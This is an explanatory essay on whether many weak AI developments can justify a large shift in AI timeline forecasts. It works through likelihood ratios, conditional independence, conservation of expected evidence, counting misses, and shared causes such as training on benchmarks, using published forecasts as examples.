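# Whether many individually weak AI developments can add up to a large timeline update

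## The argument and the arithmetic of odds

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI has no agreed definition, but a common one comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecasting report on it for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview about that report, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. In her more concrete version, the economy grows ten times faster than today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Other forecasters predict similar events, such as the full automation of AI research, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means something like a system that does most cognitive work better and more cheaply than people.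 *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a chart of how individual forecasters have revised their dates, comes with the warning that some of them changed their definition of AGI between forecasts.

Timelines have shortened a great deal. Cotra's report centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the range of current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some of this movement comes from new arguments and some from news, such as a model release, a benchmark result, a revenue figure or a failed deployment. In this report, a "development" is any such news event used as evidence about timelines.

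Most developments are weak evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a typical case in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Two models, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, performed well above his expectations. He gave this little weight because some releases are bound to be big jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he saw AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years. He also began to expect a large increase in training compute during 2026. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to a bit below 30%.

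There is a simple argument, based on a little probability theory, that a person can legitimately make a very large timeline update from pieces of evidence that hardly matter individually.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The short-timeline hypothesis is the claim that transformative AI will arrive before a given date, such as the start of 2035. The long-timeline hypothesis is the claim that it will arrive later or never. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so someone who gives the short-timeline hypothesis a probability of 20% gives it odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

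The likelihood ratio of a development is its probability if the short-timeline hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the long-timeline hypothesis is true. Suppose a benchmark record had a 55% chance of being broken this year if transformative AI arrives before 2035, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1. A ratio of 1 means the development was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it gives no evidence for either.

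Forecasts collected for 2025 suggest why a ratio might exceed 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than people who expected it later, for instance on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A high score therefore surprised the first group less. Epoch's analysis also notes that a person can hold a long timeline without expecting slow benchmark progress. For that person, a high score has a ratio near 1.

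Bayes' rule says how a probability should change on learning of a development. Write S and L for the two hypotheses and E for the development. The rule gives $P(S \mid E) = P(E \mid S)\,P(S)/P(E)$, and the same expression with L in place of S. Divide one by the other and $P(E)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid L)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(L)}$$

New odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, called this an "easy but important theorem". The overall probability of a development cancels out, so a forecaster only has to estimate how much more probable the development was under one hypothesis than under the other.

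Now add a second development. The probability of both, if S is true, is $P(E_1 \mid S) \times P(E_2 \mid S, E_1)$. The developments are conditionally independent if, once a hypothesis is assumed true, learning of one does not change the probability of the other. In that case the second factor is just $P(E_2 \mid S)$. The same goes for L, and the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two separate ratios. Nothing changes for thirty developments except the number of factors. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log-likelihood ratios (the natural logarithms of the ratios) add up:

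$$\ln \frac{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid S)}{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid L)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(E_i \mid S)}{P(E_i \mid L)}$$

Max H points out in the LessWrong essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* that the developments need only be independent given each hypothesis. His example is a coin with some fixed bias. To someone who doesn't know the bias, a run of heads makes another head more likely, but once the bias is known, the flips are independent. Similarly, a strong model release can make a second one seem more likely to someone who is unsure about timelines, and this alone doesn't make the multiplication invalid. The multiplication is invalid when the developments still depend on each other after the hypothesis is fixed, as the results do when a doctor repeats the same faulty test on the same patient.

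Alan Turing's codebreaking group added up weak evidence on a logarithmic scale. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recounts that the group entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury. Turing called a factor of ten in the odds a "ban", and the group worked in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Courts have been less receptive to this approach. MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014), a set of course notes, quotes the textbook author David MacKay, who thought a jury should multiply the likelihood ratios from each independent piece of evidence. He complained that British appeal judges had overturned a verdict because the jurors had learned to use Bayes' theorem on DNA evidence.

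### Thirty developments with a ratio of 1.1

If the short-timeline hypothesis starts at a probability of 20%, its odds are 0.25. One development with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the odds to 0.275 and the probability to 21.6%, a change few people would bother to report.

Thirty conditionally independent developments of the same strength multiply the odds by $1.1^{30}$, or about 17. This raises the odds to 4.36 and the probability to about 81%.

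| Developments in favour, net of those against | Factor on the odds | Sum of log-likelihood ratios | Probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 28.7% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.95 | 39.3% |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.91 | 62.7% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 2.86 | 81.3% |

The blog Entropic Thoughts discusses a textbook problem in which a witness sees a taxi and names its colour with 80% accuracy. The witness's statement has a ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), so two such witnesses, if independent, give 16. Thirty developments at 1.1 each give about 17, which makes them slightly stronger evidence than the two witnesses. That is strong evidence but far from proof. A person who started at 1% instead of 20% would end up at only 15%.

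The individual steps are too small to feel. I. J. Good thought that the smallest change in weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive was about a deciban or half a deciban. Half a deciban is a likelihood ratio of 1.12, and a ratio of 1.1 is just below it, at 0.41 decibans. Thirty steps of that size add up to 12.4 decibans, which anybody would notice if it arrived all at once. So a forecaster could feel no change at any of the thirty steps and still miss a large update.

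The same fact makes the argument hard to use. If people cannot intuitively distinguish a ratio of 1.1 from 1, they cannot distinguish 1.05 from 1.15 either, and repeated multiplication magnifies the difference. Thirty developments with a ratio of 1.05 raise the probability from 20% to 52%, and thirty with a ratio of 1.15 raise it to 94%. The 81% figure depends on a ratio of 1.1, and nobody has measured the ratio of a typical AI development that precisely.

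The size of the total update depends on the direction of each development as well as its strength. Suppose that twenty of the thirty developments favour short timelines with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and the other ten favour long timelines with a ratio of 1/1.1. The ten against cancel ten of those in favour, and the remaining ten multiply the odds by about 2.6, which raises the probability to about 39%. That is nearly double the starting probability, but the increase is less than a third of what it would be if all thirty favoured short timelines.

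In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers someone who starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at random. That person needs about 2,500 steps, on average, to reach 0% or 100%, but only 50 if every step goes the same way. Kwa argued that a calibrated person who follows AI closely should expect many small revisions, though replies to his post objected that real evidence may arrive in a few large lumps instead. Either way, a long series of small revisions is ordinary, but the argument for a large timeline update depends on a long series in one direction, which is unusual.

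### What counts as a large update

A timeline update can be large in two ways that don't always occur together. It can greatly change the probability that transformative AI arrives by some date, which is the measure used in the example, or it can greatly shift the median, the date by which a person thinks arrival is as likely as not.

Greenblatt's 2025 revision shows that the odds of a very short timeline can fall sharply while the median barely moves. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, because 2025 had not brought the very fast progress he had thought plausible. His probability for the start of 2033, previously his median, fell only from about 50% to 45%. The same evidence therefore reduced his odds of arrival by 2029 by a factor of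 nearly 2, and by 2033 by a factor of 1.2. His new probabilities rise 30 percentage points over the four years between those dates. If that rate continued past the start of 2033, he would reach 50% about eight months later than before.

Weak evidence can also move the median a lot when little probability falls in the years around it. Suppose a forecaster gives 48% to arrival by 2040 and 52% to arrival by 2050, with the probability rising evenly in between, so that the median is 2045. A single development with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of arrival by 2040 raises the 48% to just over 50%, which moves the median to about 2040. A timeline can also change without its median moving much. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had become only slightly earlier while its confidence in them had grown.

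The change in the odds for a stated date is the cleaner measure, because a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. Greenblatt's 2026 revision, from 15% to just under 30%, multiplied the odds by about 2.3. Nine developments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would have about the same combined effect. The revision was substantial, but much smaller than a factor of 17.

### The argument in four premises

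With these terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. Many AI developments each favour short timelines slightly.
2. The likelihood ratios of conditionally independent developments multiply.
3. Actual AI developments are close enough to conditionally independent for the product to be roughly right.
4. Forecasters who set each development aside as too weak to matter therefore end up far from where they should be.

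The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability theory, but the rest of the argument is open to dispute. The claim that many developments favour short timelines has to be judged against the whole record, including the disappointments, so a list of thirty encouraging headlines would not establish it.

Max H would probably object most strongly to the claim of near-independence. He thinks a giant product should arouse suspicion if no piece seemed surprising when it was considered, because bad numbers are a more likely explanation than a giant update that went unnoticed. Good's threshold weakens this objection somewhat, since pieces that each multiply the odds by 1.1 shouldn't seem surprising. But the worry remains, because thirty reports of what is really a single development would seem just as unremarkable.

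A forecaster who sets a development aside is in effect rounding 1.1 down to 1. Doing this once is sensible and leaves the forecast only 1.6 percentage points too low. Someone who does it thirty times is still at 20% when multiplying the odds would give 81%. In *One Argument Against An Army*, published on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how someone could do this and feel thorough about it. The citizens of an invented country suspect their neighbour, Sylvania, of sending meteors down on their cities, and they have three pieces of evidence. When someone objects that Sylvania depends on their trade, they recite the three pieces, reason that three outweigh one, and keep their belief. When someone else objects that Sylvania has no space programme, they recite the same three again. After a hundred objections they are more confident than when they began, although they have learned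 nothing new that counts against Sylvania. A forecaster with three standing reasons for a long timeline could dismiss every model release in the same way. Yudkowsky's parable illustrates the mistake, but showing that any real forecasters make it would take evidence about them.

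## When a run of weak evidence can point one way

An AI development can favour short timelines, even slightly, only if something else could have happened that would have favoured long ones. For example, if a model breaking a benchmark record counts as evidence for short timelines (a hit), then a model falling short of the record must count as evidence against them (a miss). Thirty independent hits, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would multiply the odds of short timelines by about 17, but whether such a run could plausibly happen depends on how likely the misses were.

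### Each hit implies a possible miss

The rule behind this is conservation of expected evidence, a name that comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians know it as the law of iterated expectations. Write H for a hypothesis, E for a hit and ¬E for a miss. Since one of the two results must happen,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The left side is the probability before the result comes in. The right side is the average of the probabilities after a hit and after a miss, weighted by how likely each result is. If a hit would raise the probability, a miss must lower it, because otherwise the average would exceed the original probability. The rise after a hit times the probability of a hit must equal the fall after a miss times the probability of a miss. So a result that almost everyone expects can raise the probability only slightly,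 while its absence can lower the probability a great deal.

Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, and a virtuous one too, since witches pretend to be good. If she fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Spee had seen enough trials to notice that every outcome led to the same verdict. Someone who watched a single trial would have heard only half of the reasoning and might have found it sensible. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a strong model release as a sign of short timelines and a weak one as a sign that the company is hiding something better.

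The rule allows a belief to move in one direction for a long time. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) uses the 2022 French presidential election as an example. In January the forecasting site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. Good news for Macron might raise a forecast from 60% to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, the good news has to be twice as likely as the bad. A sensible forecaster would therefore expect to move up most of the time, with an occasional larger drop. Lewis was replying to the idea, which he attributes to Yudkowsky among others, that a forecaster who keeps moving the same way must be updating badly.

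There is still a limit on how likely a large update can be. Someone who gives the short-timeline hypothesis a 20% probability can't also expect to have more than about a 25% chance of reaching 81% one day. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future beliefs would exceed 20%, even if their belief fell to zero in every other case.

### Three runs with the same ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1.1 can come from very different pairs of probabilities. Here are three, each starting from a 20% probability of short timelines. The last column gives the number of developments after which the log-likelihood ratios would sum, on average, to log 10 if the short-timeline hypothesis is true.

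| Case | Chance of a hit (short / long) | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for a miss | Probability after one miss | Developments for an expected factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% / 50% | 1.1 | 0.90 | 18.4% | about 460 |
| B | 99% / 90% | 1.1 | 0.10 | 2.4% | about 32 |
| C | 11% / 10% | 1.1 | 0.99 | 19.8% | about 4,300 |

After one hit, all three cases give 21.6%. A forecaster who looks only at hits could never tell them apart.

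In case A, a hit is close to a coin flip under either hypothesis. Even if the short-timeline hypothesis is true, the chance of thirty hits in a row is about 1.6 in 100 million. A typical set of thirty developments contains 16 or 17 hits, and the misses cancel most of their effect. About 73% of the time there will be between 14 and 19 hits, which multiplies the odds by between 0.7 and 2, a small update in either direction. So if a forecaster with probabilities like these reports thirty straight hits, it is far more likely that they left out the misses or misjudged the probabilities than that the run happened as described.

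The argument for a large update works in Case B, where steady progress is almost certain if timelines are short, but only very likely if they are long. Thirty hits in a row have a 74% chance if timelines are short and a 4% chance if they are long. Someone who starts with a 20% credence in short timelines would give the whole run a probability of about 18%, so it would be only mildly surprising. However, a single miss divides the odds of short timelines by ten, which cancels the effect of 24 hits.

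In Case C, successes are rare, as with a dramatic breakthrough in any given week. A hit gives a forecaster as much evidence as in the other two cases. A miss gives almost none, but there are so many misses that their combined weight matters a lot when someone counts headlines.

*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, explains that when two hypotheses start out equally probable, the average rise in one's probability if it is true equals the average fall if the other is true. In case B, someone who starts at 50% on short timelines will move up by 1.9 percentage points on average from one development if timelines are short, and down by the same amount if they are long. In case A, the average move is 0.13 points. Although the individual hits look identical, a case B development is roughly fifteen times as informative on average.

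The cases differ in the chance of a stall. If a hit has probability $q$ under the long-timeline hypothesis and a ratio of $r$, then the ratio for a miss is $(1-rq)/(1-q)$. This can't be negative, so if $r$ is 1.1, $q$ can't exceed about 0.91. Somebody whose long-timeline view made each advance 95% likely can claim a ratio of at most about 1.05, and only if the short-timeline view made the advance certain.

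A similar check works for the whole run and doesn't require independence. If thirty straight hits multiply the odds of a short timeline by 17, the run's probability under the long-timeline hypothesis was at most one in 17, or about 6%, because its probability under the short-timeline hypothesis was at most 100%. So a person with a long timeline can ask how likely they thought it was, before the run began, that AI would keep improving without a single disappointment. If they thought it was 50% likely, the run can at most double their odds of a short timeline. Weak evidence adds up quickly only if progress had a real chance of stalling each time under the long-timeline view and almost none under the short-timeline view. Some long-timeline views predict smooth progress for years, and for those views the factor would be close to 1.

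### Should an expected improvement shorten timelines?

In case B both sides expect each hit, so it seems odd that the hits count at all. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how, when a model such as GPT-4 comes out and is better than the previous ones, many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. Carlsmith says this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. He is writing about the risk from AI, but the same question comes up about timelines.

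In an online discussion, one poster argued that a new model that beats its predecessor ought to shorten a person's timeline, and that if it doesn't, either their current or their previous timeline was probably wrong. The poster compared this to needing three heads in a row from a coin with an 80% chance of landing heads. Before the first flip, the chance of getting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. After the first head, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The first head was the expected result and gave no new information about the coin, whose bias was already known. The chance still rose, because only two more heads were needed.

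This is correct, and it obeys conservation of expected evidence. A tail on the first flip would have reduced the chance to zero, and an 80% chance of 64% plus a 20% chance of zero averages to the original 51.2%. The first head was certain if all three flips were going to be heads and had a 59% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. An expected result can be fairly strong evidence for a hypothesis when the other result would have ruled it out. Lewis says in a footnote that people should still update on evidence they expected to see, as long as they weren't certain of seeing it.

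The best reply in the discussion was that a model release has more than two possible results. It can be worse than expected, about as expected, or better than expected, and a result that is about as expected need not shift a forecast either way. Suppose these results have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% if timelines are short, and 30%, 50% and 20% if they are long. The likelihood ratio of short to long timelines is then two thirds for a worse result, exactly 1 for the middle one, and 1.5 for a better one. The middle result is therefore no evidence for either hypothesis, even though the forecaster wasn't certain it would happen.

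Other replies disputed the analogy itself. Nobody knows the probability that AI will keep following scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. Beating the previous model is also much easier than following a scaling law, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall well short of the trend. Almost any forecaster, whatever their timeline, would have expected the next model to be better. If the probability of that improvement was 99% under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1.

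The original poster then restated the argument more formally. If a new model leaves a forecast unchanged, either the forecaster thought progress was completely predetermined, which looks overconfident, or the result happened to have no bearing on the forecast, which would take extraordinary luck if it kept happening. The poster wanted to show that releases should shorten forecasts, but I think the argument shows only that most releases should change them a little. A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 would be a coincidence in practice, but a ratio near 1 would not, and it could be slightly above or below 1.

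The coin example applies most directly to people who think transformative AI by some date requires several further advances, each of which might not arrive in time. For them, each advance meets one of those requirements, even if it was likely to happen. But they have to be able to say what result would have counted as tails.

### Counting only the hits

Suppose the probabilities are those of case C, 11% and 10%, and 30 of 300 opportunities have produced a breakthrough. A forecaster who multiplies the ratios for only the 30 breakthroughs gets a factor of 17. The other 270 opportunities each have a ratio of 0.99, and together they divide the odds by about 20. The combined factor is 0.85, so the full record slightly favours long timelines.

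The reason is that the two hypotheses predicted similar numbers of breakthroughs. The short-timeline hypothesis predicted 33 on average, the long-timeline hypothesis predicted 30, and there were 30. Even 40 breakthroughs would have multiplied the odds of short timelines by only about 2.5.

This is the usual situation for anyone who follows AI through the news. Companies announce benchmark records, but a training run that goes badly may never become public. The 270 misses go unreported. If some good news would have appeared this week under either hypothesis, its appearance has a likelihood ratio near 1, however impressive the content sounds. A forecaster who can't see the misses can still ask how many successes of that size each hypothesis predicted over the period, and compare that with the number that occurred.

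People can also forget the misses they did see. Shortly after GPT-4's release, one forum commenter listed cases where he thought people should have lengthened their timelines but hadn't. One was AlphaStar, a system that played the computer game StarCraft. He said people took it as proof that AI was superhuman at the game, and didn't revise their view when AlphaStar stopped being superhuman after its unfairly fast clicking was corrected. Another was self-driving cars, which he remembered everyone in 2015 and 2016 expecting within a few years. A second commenter remembered no such consensus. In 2016 he had put a 60% chance on a self-driving ride-hailing service operating in about ten large American cities by mid-2023, and had found mostly sceptics to bet against. Neither memory establishes what most people believed, but the second commenter at least had bets on record. Yudkowsky similarly argues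 that scientists should write down their predictions before an experiment, because afterwards they see only the branch of the argument that fits the result.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 revision, published by Redwood Research, gives an example of counting a miss. By his description, very fast progress in 2025 would have meant models that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Instead, the length of task that models could manage was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical figure of about 210 days but not a very large jump. As a result, his odds for the start of 2029 fell by about enough to cancel seven hits with a ratio of 1.1 each.

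The same observations partly counted as a hit for a later date. Greenblatt thought that progress on or somewhat above the trend was evidence against AI leveling off soon after GPT-4, and so some reason to raise his probability for 2033, but he judged that the disappointment outweighed it. Whether a development is a hit or a miss depends on the date in the hypothesis, so a list of hits for "before 2029" can't simply be reused for "before 2033".

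A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that he was making too much of one model, and that GPT-5 may have been unimpressive because OpenAI wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors and didn't alarm the public. That may well be true, and it would make the miss weaker evidence. But a forecaster who accepts this explanation after a bad release should also expect evidence to build up more slowly from then on. In case B, suppose that one release in ten is disappointing for commercial reasons unrelated to timelines. A miss then divides the odds by only 1.7 instead of ten. But misses are also more common than before if timelines are short, so an expected factor of ten takes about 95 developments instead of 32.

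### Dividing one event into many

A forecaster can also create extra hits by splitting up a single development. For example, a company might release a model along with ten benchmark records. If the release as a whole has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, but the forecaster enters each record separately at 1.1, the odds go up by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.1. With the correct ratio for each record, the ten would still multiply to 1.1, because most of the later records were nearly certain once the first few were known.

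The same problem comes up in a forecasting model that uses years instead of releases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew little except that people had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely and, after $n$ failures in a row, gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success.

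With one trial per year, the rule implies that the founders of the field should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance is 83% with one trial every two years and 99% with one per month. The choice of calendar unit should not change the forecast this much. Davidson therefore fixed the probability for a whole period first, for example 10% for the first twenty years, and then calculated the chance per trial from that. Shorter trials then get smaller chances, and the total stays the same. A forecaster can treat AI news the same way, by judging a release or a quarter as a whole before dividing it into parts.

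### Years without transformative AI

Every year that ends without transformative AI is itself a miss, and people tend to leave it off their lists because nothing happened. Davidson's framework gives a way to weigh it. He assumes a fixed but unknown chance of success in each year. If the estimated chance for the first year was $1/N$, then after $n$ failed years the estimate for the next year is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

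where $v$ is what he calls the number of virtual successes. It measures how firmly a person holds the initial estimate, and a larger $v$ means that failures change it less. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example. Starting from 1 in 100, a hundred failed trials reduce the estimate to 1 in 200 if $v$ is 1, and only to 1 in 110 if $v$ is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

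His central estimate for the first year was 1 in 300. With $v = 1$, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 bring that down to 1 in 364, and six more years would bring it to 1 in 370. Someone who never expected AGI to be easy should learn very little from its absence so far.

Davidson also gave equal initial weight to two views, one with a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 100 and the other with 1 in 1,000. By 2020, the weights had become 39% and 61%. The 64 years without AGI had cut the odds of the more optimistic view by about a third, and four or five developments that each favoured it by a ratio of 1.1 would be enough to restore them. When a view that starts at 1 in 10 is compared with the 1 in 100 view, its weight falls from 50% to 17%, which divides its odds by about five. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to distrust great confidence in very short timelines,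 but not strong evidence that AGI is far away. He thought that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard to build.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler example. Suppose that under one theory each shipment of new weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and under another the chance is 0%. If the two theories start out equally likely, three shipments without a strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%, and thirty lower it to 35%. If the first theory had put the chance at 90%, three shipments without a strike would have nearly ruled it out. The post applies this to people who warn that the next, larger AI model might be dangerous. If they gave each model a small chance of being the dangerous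 one, a series of harmless models hardly counts against them. The same is true of someone who thinks progress has a 2% chance of stalling at each release. A sceptic who confidently predicts a stall every time, however, should lose credibility quickly.

Davidson's model is seriously limited as a description of the present because it deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are. A year of rapid progress therefore has the same effect on its forecast as a year of none. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the framework useless, because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI whose chance of success anyone could estimate. That seems a fair objection to the exact numbers, but a weaker one to the comparison between views, which only requires each view to include some probability that AGI has already arrived.

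Quiet years also leave less time before a deadline, and this usually lowers the forecast more than the evidence they provide. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the simplest version of his model, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the estimate would fall from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because eleven years would remain instead of sixteen. The estimated chance per year would barely change.

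The short-timeline hypothesis also has a deadline, so time passing without transformative AI can count against it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to transformative AI within ten years, with the same risk each year. After two years without it, the chance of arrival by the original date falls to about 16%. Returning to 20% takes between two and three favorable developments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If someone had ruled out arrival in the first two years, their estimate would not fall over that period.

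## Conditional independence and what its failure does to the total

Thirty developments with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each multiply the odds of short timelines by about 17 only if the thirtieth still has a ratio of 1.1 for someone who already knows about the other twenty-nine, which it often won't.

With S for the short-timeline hypothesis and L for the long-timeline one, the chain rule gives the likelihood ratio of a whole series of developments, independent or not:

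$$\frac{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid S)}{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid L)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid S, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i \mid L, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}$$

Multiplying likelihood ratios always gives the correct total if each development's ratio is conditioned on all the earlier ones, so a forecaster who multiplies can go wrong only by using the wrong ratios. If the earlier developments made a later one certain under both hypotheses, its ratio is 1. The order of the developments affects the individual ratios but not the total. For example, if two reports of the same event each have a ratio of 1.1 on their own, and either one makes the other certain, the first to arrive gets 1.1 and the second gets 1.

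### Correlation that comes from the hypothesis

If two developments are correlated only because short timelines make both more likely, each still counts in full, just as each flip of a coin with an unknown bias counts in full as evidence about that bias.

If two pieces of weak evidence are correlated only because both depend on the hypothesis, though, the correlation is tiny. Schlosshauer and Wheeler use the result that, if two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it. If a hit has a 55% chance under S and a 50% chance under L, and the starting probability of short timelines is 20%, the hit's correlation with the hypothesis is 0.04. Two such hits then have a correlation of 0.0016, and learning of one should raise the probability of the other from 51.0% to 51.1%. Even if the chances are 99% and 90%, the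 rise is only from 91.8% to 91.9%.

Forecasters can use this to test themselves. Suppose after one benchmark record falls, a forecaster's probability that the next will fall rises from 51% to 70%. Almost none of that increase can come from a changed view of timelines, so the forecaster must believe something else connects the two records, and has to work out how that connection affects the total update.

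For two developments there is a simple way to do that. Under each hypothesis, take the probability that both happen and divide it by the probability they would have of both happening if they were independent. Call the results $A_S$ and $A_L$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the separate likelihood ratios, then

$$\text{ratio for both} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \frac{A_S}{A_L}$$

The product is still correct when the developments are dependent, as long as the dependence is equally strong under S and L. If, under both hypotheses, they occur together 1.3 times as often as they would if independent, the adjustments cancel. The product is too large when the developments are more strongly associated under L. Two reports of one event are an extreme case. If the event has a 55% chance under S and a 50% chance under L, $A_S$ is 1/0.55 and $A_L$ is 1/0.5, and correcting for them reduces the naive product from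 1.21 to 1.1.

*A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, by the philosopher Branden Fitelson, gives a definition inspired by C. S. Peirce. Two pieces of evidence are independent regarding a hypothesis if each supports it just as strongly once the other is known as it did before. Whether a pair meets this definition depends on how one measures support. In percentage points, a development with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 adds 1.6 points to a probability of 20%, 2.4 to one of 50% and 1.5 to one of 80%, so developments that are independent given each hypothesis would appear to affect each other's support. On the log-likelihood scale, each adds 0.095 whatever the starting probability. Fitelson argued that nearly every measure of support fails to meet a few natural requirements, and the log-likelihood ratio is one that meets them. With that measure, his definition requires slightly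 less than conditional independence, since $A_S$ and $A_L$ only need to be equal.

### Developments that share another cause

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) separates three kinds of dependence that can produce the same agreement among sources. The sources may have used the same evidence, they may have talked to each other, or they may share a background, as two doctors with similar training do. People often treat all three as one problem and simply discount the later reports.

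In their example of shared evidence, two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that a storm is coming. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes on a forecast correctly about 80% of the time. Starting from 50%, Alex's report raises the probability of a storm to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82% if she heard a separate forecast, but only to 76% if she heard the same one as Alex.

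Jessie's report still has some value in the second case because it makes it less likely that Alex got the forecast wrong, but its ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.5. A third friend who heard the same forecast would add less again. Even an unlimited number of such friends could only establish what the forecast was, and a forecast that is right 80% of the time can't raise the probability above 80%. Two friends who heard separate forecasts are therefore better evidence than a whole town that heard the same one. Similarly, fifty articles about a company's announcement can show that the company made it, but they can't be stronger evidence about timelines than the announcement itself.

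A shared cause can reduce the total more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies are training their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and forecasters can't tell whether they are. If they are, each benchmark record has a 90% chance of being broken under both S and L. If they aren't, the chance is 20% under S and 10% under L. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance is 55% under S and 50% under L, so the first broken record has a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

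The chance that two records are broken is 42.5% under S and 41% under L, a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. The second record therefore has a ratio of 0.94 given the first, and slightly favours long timelines. It is mostly evidence that the companies are training for benchmarks, which also makes the first record weaker evidence for short timelines. After three records the combined ratio is 1.01, and after thirty it is indistinguishable from 1.

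Thirty broken records in a row would also be much less surprising than they seem. If the hits were independent, with a 55% chance each under S and 50% under the other hypothesis, the probability of such a run would be about 1.6 in 100 million even under S. Here it is about 2% under either hypothesis. A long run of hits that each seemed close to a coin flip is therefore a good reason to look for a shared cause.

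This example has the same structure as a model in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, where an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives positive reports at random with some fixed probability. In the example, the benchmarks are the instrument, and they are unreliable if companies train for them. In the model, a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different prediction of a hypothesis, can lower confidence in that hypothesis. This tends to happen when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable one would usually report positively, and when the predictions often fail even if the hypothesis is true.

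*The corroboration paradox* (Wagner 2013) discusses the general case, in which two pieces of evidence each support a hypothesis but together support it no more strongly than either does alone. The philosopher John Pollock argued that such cases have negligible probability if nothing is known about how the evidence is connected, so people may assume corroboration by default. That is little help to someone who follows AI, because companies have an obvious motive to train for benchmarks, which could connect the results.

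Learning about the shared cause makes the developments independent again. Each broken record has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the companies were training for the benchmarks and 2 if they weren't, so it helps to find out how they trained their models before counting the scores. A hypothesis made up of several scenarios creates the same kind of dependence, because early developments change which scenario is most likely.

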